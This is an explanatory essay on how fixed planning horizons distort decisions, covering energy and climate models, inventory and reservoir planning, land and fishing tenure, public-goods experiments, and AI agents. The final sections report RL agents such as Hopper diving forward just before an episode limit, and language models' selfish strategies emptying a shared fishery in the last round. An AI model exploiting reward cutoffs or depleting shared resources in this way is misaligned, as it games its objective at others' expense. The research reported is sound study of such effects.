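Investment in the last year of a plan only adds capacity for later years, so an optimizer whose horizon ends that year allocates none. Planners who want some have to specify it by hand. Porter (1970) discussed this problem in *Terminal-Year Investment in Finite-Horizon Planning Models* and called late investment in such a model "incongruous".

Planners usually solved this by making final-year investment depend on final-year output. Suppose a country produces 100 units in the last year, and each extra unit of yearly output requires 3 units of investment the year before. If the planner assumes that output will grow by 4 per cent after the plan ends, final-year investment has to be 12 units. If the planner assumes 7 per cent, it has to be 21. If the country can save at most 15 units, the plan is feasible at 4 per cent growth but not at 7, even though nothing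 in the plan determines the later growth rate.

Porter found that planners used varied and arbitrary rules, and that whether a plan appeared feasible depended heavily on the rule chosen. He also argued that planners could not avoid this arbitrariness, because the criteria most of them would accept exclude very few rules.

Productive capacity wears out, so investing too little runs it down just as overfishing runs down a fish stock. Suppose a country has 30 power stations that each last 30 years, and it replaces one every year. If it stops building for the last five years of a plan and imports electricity instead, it will have to build six stations in the first year after the plan rather than one. At the end of the plan, its remaining stations will have 300 years of service left between them, compared with 435 if building had continued.

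Climate-economy models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, face the same difficulty. The best known is DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus. In its 2016 version, the optimizer chooses the share of world output that is saved and invested for most of the model's 500 years, but the code fixes that share at about 26 per cent for the last 50. Porter described this kind of rule, which ties final investment to final output. It probably does little harm in DICE because the cutoff is centuries away. But the rule covers only savings. Emissions in the last period cause their damage after the cutoff, so the optimizer gains nothing by cutting them.

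Some planners extend the last year instead of choosing an investment rule. By default, the energy planning software PLEXOS treats the last year as repeating forever, according to Energy Exemplar's *LT Plan End Effects Method*. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the repetitions together carry 20 times the weight of the last year itself, which strongly favours plans that leave a system that is cheap to run. The software requires a nonzero discount rate because the repeated costs would otherwise be infinite. The assumption suits a system in a steady state, but not one that burns the last of its gas in the final year, because no gas would be left for the repetitions.

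Murphy and Soyster (1986), in *End effects in capacity expansion models with finite horizons*, discuss two ways of approximating the years after the cutoff, and Walker uses both to limit the error. One makes all later decisions follow a fixed pattern, such as repeating every year. This restricts the planner, so the plan costs at least as much as the best plan with no cutoff. The other merges the requirements of all later years into a discounted total. That total is easier to meet than each year's requirement separately, so the calculated cost is no higher than that of the best plan with no cutoff. The true minimum lies between these two costs, so if they are close, the fixed-pattern plan is nearly as good as possible.

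Walker applied the method to the US Army's model of enlistments and promotions and to a model that schedules courses at the Defense Language Institute. The method produced plans within 1 per cent of the infinite-horizon optimum, using as little as twice the computation of the ordinary finite-horizon model. The guarantee depends on the planner's assumptions about later years, so it no longer applies if the Army turns out to need far more soldiers in year 25 than the infinite-horizon model assumes.

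### A wind farm with ten years left to count

Energy models have particular difficulty with plants that outlast the horizon. Suppose a model has ten years left and must choose between a wind farm and a gas plant with the same output. Both last 30 years. The wind farm costs £1,000 million to build and £10 million a year to run, and the gas plant costs £400 million to build and £60 million a year to run. The table gives total costs at a 5 per cent discount rate.

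| What the model counts | Wind farm | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 years | £1,154m | £1,322m |
| Ten years, with the full building cost | £1,077m | £863m |
| Ten years, with a salvage value | £580m | £664m |

The wind farm is cheaper over its lifetime. But if the model includes the full building cost and only ten years of operation, the gas plant appears £214 million cheaper. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues explain that this method, called truncation, favours plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines, over wind, solar and hydropower. They found that truncation was not uncommon in published studies.

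The salvage value in the last row gives the model credit for the part of the plant's life that it doesn't count. If a plant costs $C$ to build, lasts $L$ years and operates for $n$ years before the cutoff, and the discount rate is $d$, a common formula for the credit is

$$C\left(1 - \frac{(1+d)^{n} - 1}{(1+d)^{L} - 1}\right).$$

With $n = 10$, $L = 30$ and $d = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.629 divided by 3.322, or 0.19, so the credit is 81 per cent of the building cost. The credit is more than two thirds, even though only 20 of the 30 years remain, because the formula treats the building cost as a loan. Someone who borrows for 30 years at 5 per cent and makes equal yearly payments still owes 81 per cent after ten years, because the early payments mostly cover interest.

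The credit comes at the cutoff, so the model also has to discount it by ten years, which reduces it to about 50 per cent of the building cost. The model therefore charges the plant the other half. Without this discounting, it would charge only 19 per cent, which would bias it towards plants that are expensive to build.

Annuities give the same answer by another route. The modeller converts the building cost into equal yearly payments of

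$$C \times \frac{d}{1-(1+d)^{-L}},$$

which is 6.5 per cent of $C$ in the example, and counts only those that fall before the cutoff. The ten payments have a present value of 50 per cent of $C$. urbs' *Economic Parameters*, the documentation of an energy planning model, describes a version that first adds up all the payments and then subtracts those due after the horizon. *Discounting Approaches in Multi-Year Investment Modelling for Energy Systems* (2025) uses the example of a plant built in 2040 with a life of 15 years, in a model that ends in 2050. Its costs continue until 2054, so the salvage value removes the last four years of them. A plant built in the final year is charged for just that year.

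*Transmission Expansion and Energy Storage Planning under Great Britain's Uncertain Energy Transition* (2026), which plans the British grid from 2030 to 2050, assumes that each asset loses the same amount of value every year instead of using the loan formula. Under that rule, the credit for the plants in the example is two thirds of the building cost, or 41 per cent after discounting. The wind farm is still the better choice, but its advantage falls from £85 million to £32 million. If the plants were closer in value, the choice of depreciation rule could decide which one the model builds.

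Both rules base the credit on what a plant cost, which may differ from what it will be worth. Suppose a carbon tax begins just after the cutoff, raising the gas plant's running costs from £40 million to £80 million a year. Over 30 years the gas plant costs £1,321 million, and the wind farm is still cheaper at £1,154 million. But with a ten-year horizon and a loan-style salvage value, the gas plant costs £510 million and the wind farm £580 million, so the model picks gas. The salvage value corrects the building cost, but the model still leaves out 20 years of higher running costs.

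Ruiz Manuel and colleagues report that few studies have tested these corrections, and that those few found end effects even when models used both discounting and salvage values. They expect annuities to have similar problems. Running the model past the year of interest and ignoring the results for the extra years is more reliable, especially if the model includes long-term storage or a carbon budget.

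Modellers seldom extend a model beyond its target year, or seldom report it. Of 308 studies that relied on a single energy model, 181 gave enough detail for Ruiz Manuel and colleagues to compare their horizons. Only 15 of these, about 8 per cent, reported such an extension. Horizons also seem to be getting shorter, by roughly a year for each year of publication, because so many studies stop at 2050, the date of many climate targets. The plants that would help meet a 2050 target are often built in the 2040s, so the model counts only a few years of their operation.

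The review covers scientific articles but not government reports. It also counts modelling practices without rerunning the models, so it can't show how many of the 166 other studies would have recommended different plants with a longer horizon. The question matters beyond energy research because many large models that project greenhouse gas emissions are built around an energy model of this kind.

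### Stock left in the warehouse

Researchers have measured the end effect more directly in factory planning, where they can simulate hundreds of periods and compare each method with the best possible schedule. *A Note on Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* (van den Heuvel and Wagelmans, 2002) gives the example of a factory that sells 100 units per period and pays 800 to set up each batch and 1 to store a unit for one period. Larger batches save on set-ups but cost more to store. The best batch covers four periods and costs 800 to set up and 600 to store, or 350 per period.

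A planner with a five-period horizon plans to have no stock left at the end. Making one batch for all five periods costs 1,800, which is less than splitting production and paying for a second set-up, so the planner makes one batch every five periods. The average cost is 360 per period, or 2.9 per cent above the minimum. With a six-period horizon, the planner makes two batches that cover three periods each, and the excess rises to 4.8 per cent. A four-period horizon gives the minimum cost. Lengthening the horizon can therefore make a plan worse if the new length doesn't fit the lowest-cost production cycle.

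Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng (2001), in *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*, propose giving the leftover stock a value. If $I$ units remain, $K$ is the set-up cost, $h$ the storage cost, $D$ the demand per period and $Q$ the best batch size, the value is

$$V(I) = K - \frac{h}{2D}(Q - I)^2.$$

For this factory, $Q$ is 400. An empty warehouse is worth nothing, a stock of 100 units is worth 350, and a full batch of 400 is worth 800 because it lets the factory skip a set-up. Each unit adds less than the one before, since it will sit in storage for longer. When demand is constant, these values lead the planner to the best long-run schedule.

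Fisher and colleagues tested the method with changing demand and regular replanning. Unless the horizon was very short, it clearly outperformed two standard methods, which gave leftover stock no value, in all but a few cases. Van den Heuvel and Wagelmans suspected the comparison was unfair, because the formula needs an estimate of demand after the horizon and the standard methods used none. They repeated the tests with another method that also gave leftover stock no value but extended the horizon by filling in expected demand for later periods. The table shows how far each method's cost was above the minimum over 300 periods.

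| Demand and horizon | No value for leftovers | Leftovers valued | Horizon extended with expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady, 3 periods | 5.3% | 15.6% | 12.2% |
| Fairly steady, 5 periods | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Fairly steady, 10 periods | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Strongly seasonal, 5 periods | 9.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Strongly seasonal, 10 periods | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With fairly steady demand and a five-period horizon, both methods that used forecasts removed most of the excess cost, so most of the benefit came from the forecasts themselves. Valuing the leftovers worked slightly better with steady demand, but extending the horizon worked better with seasonal demand, because the formula for valuing leftovers averages the coming demand and so loses its peaks and troughs. In the later *A comparison of methods for lot-sizing in a rolling horizon environment* (2005), van den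 Heuvel and Wagelmans concluded that several methods can use such forecasts just as effectively.

The three-period result shows that a reasonable terminal value can still do harm when the horizon is very short. All of these tests assume that the planner knows the average demand, its trend and its seasonal pattern. Estimating these from past sales reportedly made little difference, but the simulations did not include abrupt changes in demand, such as a factory losing its main customer.

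### The price of water behind a dam

A hydropower operator who empties a reservoir must wait for rain or melting snow to refill it, whereas a warehouse operator can restock by paying a set-up cost. Hydropower operators who schedule one day or one week at a time therefore need a rule for the water left at the end. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower to Guide Wholesale Market* (2025) describes two such rules for daily schedules. The operator can require a certain volume at the end of the day or use a water value, which is the estimated future revenue from storing one more unit.

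A water value usually has to fall as the reservoir fills, because the last water in a nearly empty reservoir may prevent a blackout, while extra water in a full one may spill over the dam. According to its *water values* documentation, the power-system simulator Antares divides the water remaining at the end of each week into slices and assigns the highest value to the bottom slice.

Girard (2026), in *Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms*, measured how much the choice of value matters. He simulated a dry year for a Norwegian reservoir from a European planning dataset, with the operator planning one week at a time. The results are the extra costs compared with those of an operator who knew the whole year's weather in advance.

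| Value of the water left each week | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Exact value for that year | 0% |
| Average over 11 weather years, including the dry one | 0.25% |
| Average that leaves out the dry year | 3.07% |
| None | 57.7% |
| Value from a single wet year | 69.7% |

Weekly planning costs no more than planning the whole year at once if it uses the exact value of the water left in the reservoir at the end of each week, as the theory of terminal values predicts. A real operator can't know that value, because they have to set a price before knowing what kind of year is coming. The fairest test is therefore to use an average of values that leaves out the dry year, which removes about 95 per cent of the extra cost of weekly planning. Using a value from a single wet year is worse than using none, because water is worth almost nothing when it is plentiful, and a value that low leads the operator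 to drain the reservoir.

Only the water value changes between these runs, so the differences in cost must come from it. However, the runs cover one reservoir in one unusually dry year and leave out its interaction with other reservoirs. The 57.7 per cent figure measures the effect of setting the water value to zero, a mistake operators have long known how to avoid, so it is not an estimate of what power companies lose.

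Planners of storage for a future energy system face the same problem, but have no past operators to learn from. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, models a fully renewable Europe that stores hydrogen in salt caverns for periods with little wind or sun. The model covers one year in monthly steps, and the operator knows the weather only for the current month. Schmidt notes that without an added condition, the planner would empty the caverns "greedily" by the end of the year. That would make the results useless, because the modeled year is supposed to represent every year.

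Schmidt therefore lets the planner choose how much hydrogen to start with, and penalizes ending the year at any other level. The penalty per unit is as high as the cost of a power cut. A large starting stock makes winter safer but increases the risk of missing the year-end target. In the results, the operator stockpiles hydrogen against extreme weather, which an operator with perfect foresight doesn't need to do. He warns that the target is only a rough proxy for the value of stored energy in the following year, and may distort both how the caverns are used and decisions about what to build. The European Commission has set similar targets for natural gas storage, so the approach is at least realistic.

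In a model of California's water system, putting a calculated value on stored water led to less cautious operation than an approximation of past practice. Khadem, Rougé and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Economic Value of Interannual Reservoir Storage in Water Resource Systems*, based the model on the Central Valley, with 30 reservoirs, 22 aquifers and 51 farming and urban areas that need water. They split 72 years of river flows into single years. The operator knows the flows within each year but not those of later years. Knowing the current year's flows is fairly realistic because the spring snowpack gives months of warning. Because later flows are unknown, the model puts a value on the water left at the end of each year.

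To find that value, a search program ran all 72 years with each of many possible water values and kept those with the highest total benefit. If several did equally well, it chose the lowest. The resulting plan reduced the average yearly water shortage by 80 per cent and the cost of that shortage by 98 per cent, compared with an approximation of how operators had historically run the system. The historical operation had been more cautious, holding back water that would have been worth more to farms and cities straight away.

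These gains come from a comparison with cautious operators, not with a model that valued leftover water at zero, so they don't measure the end effect. The search also fitted its water values to the recorded flows, so the savings could be smaller in a future with longer droughts, when some of the water that the historical operators held back might be worth keeping.

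## What people do when their claim on a resource is about to end

The evidence about people comes from laboratory games and from comparing farmers, fishers and countries whose claims on a resource differ. Researchers rely on these sources because they can't rerun a fishing village's history with a different final year, as they can with a planning model.

Fixed-term rights to natural resources are common. *Natural resource use with limited-tenure property rights* (Costello and Kaffine, 2008) lists three-year hunting concessions in Namibia and Zambia, 10- to 25-year logging concessions in Indonesia and 20-year fishing concessions in Mexico. Other users hold claims with no end date but could lose them in any year, because a government might seize them or a village might give them to someone else.

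### An end date and a risk of eviction

Suppose a load of manure improves a field by the same amount in each of the next five years. A farmer who is sure to keep the field that long gets the whole benefit. A farmer with an 11 per cent chance of losing the field each year can expect about 80 per cent of it. A farmer who will lose the field on a known date gets the whole benefit from manure spread at least five years before that date, but less from each later year's load, down to 20 per cent in the final year.

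The risk of losing a claim works like a higher discount rate, so it should cause mild neglect of the resource all the time. A known end date is a fixed horizon and should cause severe neglect as it approaches.

Most field studies measure the risk of losing a claim. In rural China, village leaders periodically take plots back and redistribute them, for example because some families have grown, and farmers usually don't know when this will happen. In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002) studied the effects of this risk using a 1995 survey of 727 households in 31 northeastern villages. They estimated each plot's risk from how long farmers had kept their plots and from the characteristics of the plot, household and village. The median plot had about an 11 per cent chance of changing hands in a year.

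They then compared two kinds of fertilizer. Organic fertilizer, a mixture of manure, dredged soil and plant waste, improves the soil for four or five years, while chemical fertilizer works for a single season. Farmers used less organic fertilizer where the risk was higher, and a 10 per cent increase in risk went with almost 4 per cent less use. Their use of chemical fertilizer did not clearly differ. If farmers in the high-risk villages had just been poorer or less diligent, they would probably have used less of both.

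Nearly all the differences in risk were between villages, so something else about those villages could explain the result. Jacoby and colleagues also compared plots within the same household. In their sample, 108 households farmed both a collective plot and a private one. Village leaders rarely take private plots, and these households used more organic fertilizer on them than on their collective plots. They used about the same amount of chemical fertilizer on both. The difference in organic fertilizer was close to what the comparison between villages predicts for a plot with no risk of being taken.

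The survey provides less evidence about known end dates. For about a third of the collective plots, farmers said they knew when their contract would expire, but many of those contracts had already expired or were about to. On the 89 plots whose contracts ran until 2000 or later, farmers seemed to use more organic fertilizer and to respond less to the general risk in their village, but these differences only approached statistical significance.

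Jacoby and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing farmers their plots for 15 or 30 years would raise the value of the median plot by less than 1 per cent, because an extra cubic metre of organic fertilizer adds only about 18 kilograms of maize. They acknowledge that farmers would start to run down the soil again as the guarantee neared its end. They also found no sign that farmers at higher risk of losing their plots spent less time levelling land and clearing ditches, or rotated their crops less.

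Other data from China suggest larger losses. In *Reallocating wealth*, Leight (2013) used villages' past land redistributions to estimate the effect of insecurity. A higher chance of losing a plot reduced farm inputs and output by around one standard deviation. The effect has the same direction in both studies, but its size remains uncertain.

### Disappearing forests and untouched oil

Owners who might lose a resource don't always use it faster. A logger needs little more than a saw, but an oil company has to pay for exploration, wells and pipelines before it can sell anything, so it may never drill if it fears losing the field.

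Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, found both patterns across countries. They couldn't observe the risk of seizure directly, so they built an index from political conditions, such as the type of government and the frequency of political violence, weighting each by how well it predicted investment in the whole economy. They then compared the index with how countries used their forests and oil.

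| Effect of one standard deviation more security | Size |
|---|---|
| Change in forest area over five years | 2.3 percentage points more favourable |
| Oil wells drilled | 46% more |
| Oil production relative to reserves | 25% higher |

The forest figure comes from 71 countries between 1980 and 1985 and equals about half the average change in forest area over that period. It became smaller and statistically insignificant when Bohn and Deacon used a method that gives less weight to unusual countries. The oil effects disappeared when they compared each country only with itself over time. Ownership security changes slowly, so this test has little variation to measure, but the result leaves open the possibility that countries with secure ownership pump more oil for some other reason.

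Unlike a company still deciding whether to drill, one that has already paid for its wells can gain by pumping quickly before anyone takes the field. Bohn and Deacon found some evidence of this in separate analyses of 25 countries. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security was low and changeable, production rose as risk rose. In four other countries, production fell as risk rose, and the remaining 18 showed no significant effect.

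A known end date should have a similar effect. A company with 30 years left on its licence has time to recover the cost of a new well, but one with two years left will probably drill no new wells and pump as much as it can from the ones it has.

### Renewing the licence of a user who leaves enough

A state that doesn't want to give up a fishery permanently can offer to renew the licence if enough fish remain at the end. Costello and Kaffine work out when this offer is strong enough to make a company leave that many fish. In their model, a company can fish as it likes for $T$ years. If the stock then meets a target, the company believes it has a probability $\theta$ of getting another $T$ years on the same terms. If the stock falls short, the company loses the fishery.

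In the 20-round fishery from earlier sections, the owner takes $k/2$ a round, and emptying the fishery in the last round adds another $k/2$. Without discounting, the value $V$ of a licence to an owner who always meets a target of $k/2$ satisfies

$$V = T\,\frac{k}{2} + \theta V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{Tk/2}{1-\theta}.$$

Leaving the fish is worthwhile if $\theta V$ is at least $k/2$, which means

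$$\theta \ge \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

A renewal chance of just under 5 per cent is enough for a 20-round licence, but it has to be 50 per cent for a one-round licence.

Real fish grow more slowly and companies discount future profits. If the stock grows at a rate of up to $r$ a year and the discount factor is $\beta$, Costello and Kaffine find that the lowest chance of renewal that protects the stock is

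$$\theta = \frac{2(1-\beta)}{(1-\beta+r\beta)+\beta^{T}(1-\beta-r\beta)}.$$

They apply the formula to spiny lobster and abalone off Baja California, Mexico. The same cooperatives fish both species under the same 20-year concessions, but lobster stocks can grow by about 34 per cent a year and abalone stocks by only 6 per cent.

| Lowest chance of renewal that protects the stock | Lobster | Abalone |
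|---|---|---|
| One-year concession, β = 0.97 | 87% | 99% |
| 20-year concession, β = 0.97 | 31% | 82% |
| Extremely long concession, β = 0.97 | 17% | 68% |
| 20-year concession, β = 0.95 | 36% | 96% |

The more slowly a stock grows, the stronger the temptation for harvesters to take all of it before their claim ends. With a $\beta$ of 0.97, emptying the lobster grounds would yield about six years' normal catch at once, while emptying the slower-growing abalone beds would yield about 23 years' worth.

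The lobster fishery has had consistently high catches and earned a sustainability certificate in 2004, while legal catches of abalone have fallen. This fits the model, but it compares only two species, which may differ in other ways, such as how easily poachers can take them. Costello and Kaffine call the match loose and suggest that the concessions explain only part of the difference. They did not test whether changing the renewal rule changes how people fish.

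To make the company follow a permanent owner's plan, the state must also require exactly the stock that such an owner would leave. If it requires less and renewal is uncertain, the company will take more in the final year than a permanent owner would. If it requires too much, the company may give up on renewal and take everything.

Suppose the chance of renewal in the 20-round fishery is 8 per cent. If the target is half the full stock, the owner leaves the fish in the last round, giving up $0.5k$ for a chance of future licences worth about $0.87k$. If the state raises the target to nine tenths, the owner would have to give up $0.9k$ for a chance worth $0.83k$, and so empties the fishery. A state that can't guarantee renewal may therefore save more fish by setting a lower target.

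The offer also depends on the state being able to count the fish, which the model assumes. Inspecting catches during the licence wouldn't be enough, because they look normal until the final year.

### Looking a fixed distance ahead

Some owners have no end date but still seem to ignore what happens beyond a certain point in the future. Representatives of oil companies told Spiro that their firms don't start projects unless they expect them to make a profit within 15 to 20 years. Scandinavian officials who manage state-owned resources said that the distant future was too uncertain to include in a business plan, and that saving resources for it would be bad policy. They extract as long as the price covers the cost of extracting a little more.

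These conversations were informal, so they can't establish how common such thinking is. The companies also told Spiro that they use very high interest rates, which would have much the same effect as a cutoff. At 15 per cent, a dollar of profit in 20 years is worth only 6 cents today. A company that won't start a slow project may also still care about the oil it could sell from a later project.

The US Social Security programme pays retirement and disability benefits mainly from a tax on wages, and keeps trust funds for years when the tax doesn't cover the benefits. Every year its trustees check whether the money will last for the next 75 years, and publish the result.

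A programme can pass this check and fail it a year later even if every forecast comes true. Suppose its income is always 15 per cent of the nation's taxable wages, while its costs start at 11.3 per cent and rise by 0.1 points a year, reaching 18.7 per cent in year 75. Costs average exactly 15 per cent over the 75 years, so the plan balances. If we ignore interest and wage growth, the fund grows for 37 years, then shrinks to zero by the end of year 75.

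A year later, the window covers years 2 to 76. The surplus from year 1 is still in the fund, but year 76 has a shortfall of 3.8 per cent of wages and no money to cover it. After ten years, the window includes ten such years, and the programme's deficit averages about 0.57 per cent of wages over the 75 years. The whole deficit is due to costs that were always coming but used to fall outside the trustees' window.

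The trustees therefore also look at where the fund is heading at the end of the window. They measure this with the trust fund ratio, the reserves at the start of a year divided by that year's costs. Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) lists the ratio's stability at the end of the period among the critical factors in judging the programme. What the trustees call sustainable solvency requires the ratio to stay positive for all 75 years and be stable or rising at the end. The plan in the example fails this test because its fund is shrinking towards zero. The test is a terminal constraint on the fund's direction as well as its size, so moving the window is less likely to reveal a new deficit.

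The programme currently fails the simpler test too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), the Social Security trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in late 2032, and the retirement and disability funds combined in 2034. The trustees put the 75-year deficit at 4.42 per cent of taxable wages, up from 3.82 per cent the year before. Moving the 75-year window forward a year can explain only a small part of that increase. To add 0.6 points to the average, the added year would need a shortfall of about 45 per cent of wages, far more than the whole programme costs.

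The trustees also project that income will cover about 65 per cent of costs in 2100. If Congress raised taxes just enough to close the average gap, the programme would collect more than it needed in the early years and still fall short at the end, as in the example.

### Games with a known last round

Laboratory experiments can vary the end date while keeping everything else the same. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) put 180 students into groups of four that stayed together for the whole game. Each student received five tokens per round. Keeping a token earned its owner a dollar, while investing it earned all four members 50 cents each. Investing a token therefore earned the group twice as much as keeping it, but earned the investor only half as much.

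Some groups knew they would play exactly six rounds, and others knew they would play 11. In the remaining groups, the experimenters rolled a die after each round and stopped the game on a six. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of five, that students invested.

| | Six rounds | Eleven rounds | Random ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three rounds | 2.64 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| Round 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
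| Round 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |
| Last three rounds | 1.89 | 0.98 | 2.75 |

The clearest test is round 6, when students playing their last round invested about half as much as students who knew they had five more to play. Both groups had played the same number of rounds, so boredom or experience can't explain the difference.

The late-round figures for games with random endings are less certain because most of those games had already ended by chance. Only five of the 15 groups reached round 6, and three reached round 11. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that the groups that lasted had been unusually generous from the start.

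Earlier experiments had more consistent results for the end of the game than for average investment. Anderson and colleagues report that Tan and Wei compared games of exactly ten rounds with games that had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Investment fell steeply near the known end, but average investment did not differ significantly. Lugovskyy and colleagues also found no significant difference across all their games, though groups of four invested more when the ending was random.

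Spiro cites experimental work by van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans in which people with a large stock of an exhaustible resource paid less attention to spreading it over time than a perfectly rational owner would. The oil owners in Spiro's model similarly ignore scarcity while their stock is large.

*Averting depletion in a two-player common pool resource game* (Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 58 pairs of volunteers drew on a shared pool that refilled only if the pair took no more than half. Before each round, the experimenters told them the probability of playing another one. The researchers calculated that two self-interested players could sustain mutual restraint only if that probability was at least 69 per cent. Pairs showed more mutual restraint at or above that level, but many also held back below it, where the theory predicts that they would take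 everything.

This result is weaker evidence than the student game. The probabilities were made up, and Bonfrisco and colleagues analysed their effect in eight ways with mixed results. The volunteers' rewards also did not depend on how they played, and it is easier to be generous with points than with money.

### One owner or many

The farmers and the students both cut back on what would benefit them only if the relationship continued. But the end of the game matters to the students for a different reason than the end of a licence does to a fishing company.

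If one person controlled all four accounts in the student game, a known end would do no harm. They would invest every token in every round, including the last, because each investment doubles the money at once. In a real group, each member gains by free riding, which means keeping their tokens while the others invest. Members may still invest while more rounds remain, because the others could respond to free riding by keeping their own tokens. Nobody can respond in the last round, so a known end makes free riding worse.

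The fishery has the opposite pattern. A single owner takes all the fish in the last round, round 20, even with nobody to free ride on. With more users, the collapse comes earlier. Suppose ten companies share the fishery. If all of them hold back, each catches $0.05k$ in round 19 and $0.1k$ in round 20. A company that instead takes everything the others leave in round 19 catches $0.55k$ in that round.

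A remedy for free riding may therefore do nothing to stop users from depleting a resource before their claim ends. Giving a lake to a single company for ten years ends the free riding, but the company has no reason to preserve the fish beyond year ten. Conditional renewal might help with both problems. In *Limited-Tenure Concessions for Collective Goods*, Quérou, Tomini and Costello (2021) show that, in theory, several users can be led to provide a shared good efficiently if they hold limited-term licences that they can renew only by contributing enough.

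*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that separates the two problems more directly. Groups of five players drew on a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a group took no more than half the pool, it refilled for the next group, made up of different people. Otherwise the next group got nothing. Players earned nothing from later groups' harvests, so anyone who cared only about their own earnings would take the full 20.

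When players decided individually how much to take, groups almost always destroyed the resource. Most of the damage came from a minority who took far more than their sustainable share. In another version, the players voted on the amount and everyone received the median, so a few greedy players could no longer decide the outcome. Groups then consistently preserved the resource. Voting didn't preserve it if the vote bound only some of the players.

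Even with voting, players earned nothing by leaving units behind. If most of them had cared only about their own earnings, the median vote would have been 20 and the first group would have emptied the pool. Voting worked because most players were willing to give something up for strangers who came later, as long as the others had to do the same. A company that maximizes its profit until its licence ends has no such majority to restrain it.

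## What artificial agents do near the end of an episode

While human volunteers bring their own attitudes to strangers into an experiment, an artificial agent has the objective its developers give it. Developers often include a cutoff in that objective without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually practises in episodes, acting for a fixed number of steps before the program resets the environment. Resets expose the agent to more varied situations than one long run would. But if the program adds up reward only until the reset, whatever the agent leaves behind is worth nothing to it. Tests also create cutoffs, because a researcher comparing how well agents manage a fishery has to stop the game at some point to score them.

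### Time limits in training

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguished two situations that training programs had often treated alike. In the first, the task itself ends at the time limit, and the agent should do as well as it can before then. In the second, developers want the agent to carry on indefinitely and use the limit only to vary its training.

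When the task really ends at the time limit, the best action can depend on how much time is left. In one toy problem, the agent starts in a safe place, where it can wait for no reward. It earns 1 point for jumping into a trap, but loses 1 point for every further step it spends there. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth. An agent that cannot tell how many steps remain can do no better than wait forever. If the episode unexpectedly ran for five more steps, the agent that jumped would finish with −4 points.

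Time pressure can also make risks worthwhile. In another task, a car is stuck in a slow queue. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place, while overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of doing so but a 10 per cent chance of a crash. If the exit is one place away and only one step remains, overtaking is better. With unlimited time, staying in the queue is certain to get the car to the exit, while repeatedly trying to overtake succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their risks, while agents without it learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

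Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot had a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This gained it a little distance, but it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Balance works like a resource that the robot needs for 299 steps and has no use for afterwards.

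For a robot that should keep hopping, this dive is a failure. The remedy is to add the estimated value of the last state to the rewards that the agent collected before the time limit:

$$r_1 + \beta r_2 + \dots + \beta^{T-1} r_T + \beta^{T}\, \hat v(s_T).$$

Here $s_T$ is the situation at the time limit and $\hat v$ is the agent's current estimate of how much reward it could still earn from there. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the agent improves its estimates partly by using other estimates. The agent learns this terminal value from experience, so nobody has to solve the endless problem in advance.

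Suppose an agent manages the fishery from earlier sections and must take either half or all of the fish each round. Without bootstrapping, taking everything just before the time limit earns $k$ and taking half earns $k/2$. With bootstrapping and $\beta = 0.95$, a full fishery is worth $10k$ to an agent that always takes half. Taking half therefore earns $0.5k + 0.95 \times 10k = 10k$, and taking everything still earns only $k$.

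With bootstrapping, a Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. Pardo and colleagues got a similar result with an agent that pushes a cube to a series of targets. It trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, but in 1,000-step tests it reached far more targets than an agent trained without bootstrapping.

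The method depends on reliable estimates. An agent that always starts with a full lake and practises for only a few rounds may never learn the value of a half-empty one. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting state.

In 2018, OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of practice environments, treated a time-out by default as the end of the task. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports time-outs as "truncated" and real endings, such as a fall, as "terminated". A training program can then add the estimated value of continuing after a time-out and leave it out after a real ending.

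Bootstrapping counts only the reward the same agent would earn if it continued. If the agent's job really ends after round 20 and another agent takes over the fishery, it has no later reward of its own to estimate, so bootstrapping gives it no reason to leave any fish.

### Language models and the last harvest

Large language models learn mostly from text. Researchers test them in resource games by describing the rules in a prompt, often including the number of rounds. The model then has to work out or recall how a known ending affects the best strategy.

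The 20-round fishery comes from one of these tests. Willis and colleagues used three of the smaller commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. Some prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and others asked for a selfish one. For each game, the researchers collected 512 strategies of each kind from each model.

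They score a group's total catch from 0 to 1. A score of 1 requires the plan worked out earlier, which empties the fishery in the last round and catches $10.5k$. Emptying it in the first round catches only $k$ and scores 0. A group that held back in every round would score

$$\frac{10k - k}{10.5k - k} \approx 0.947.$$

No group can get a perfect score without destroying the resource, although most of the score depends on preserving it until then.

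Willis and colleagues ran the strategies against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player, seven-round game. The selfish strategies of all three models almost always took the larger amount in the last round. Among the collective strategies, only Gemini's strongly tended to do so.

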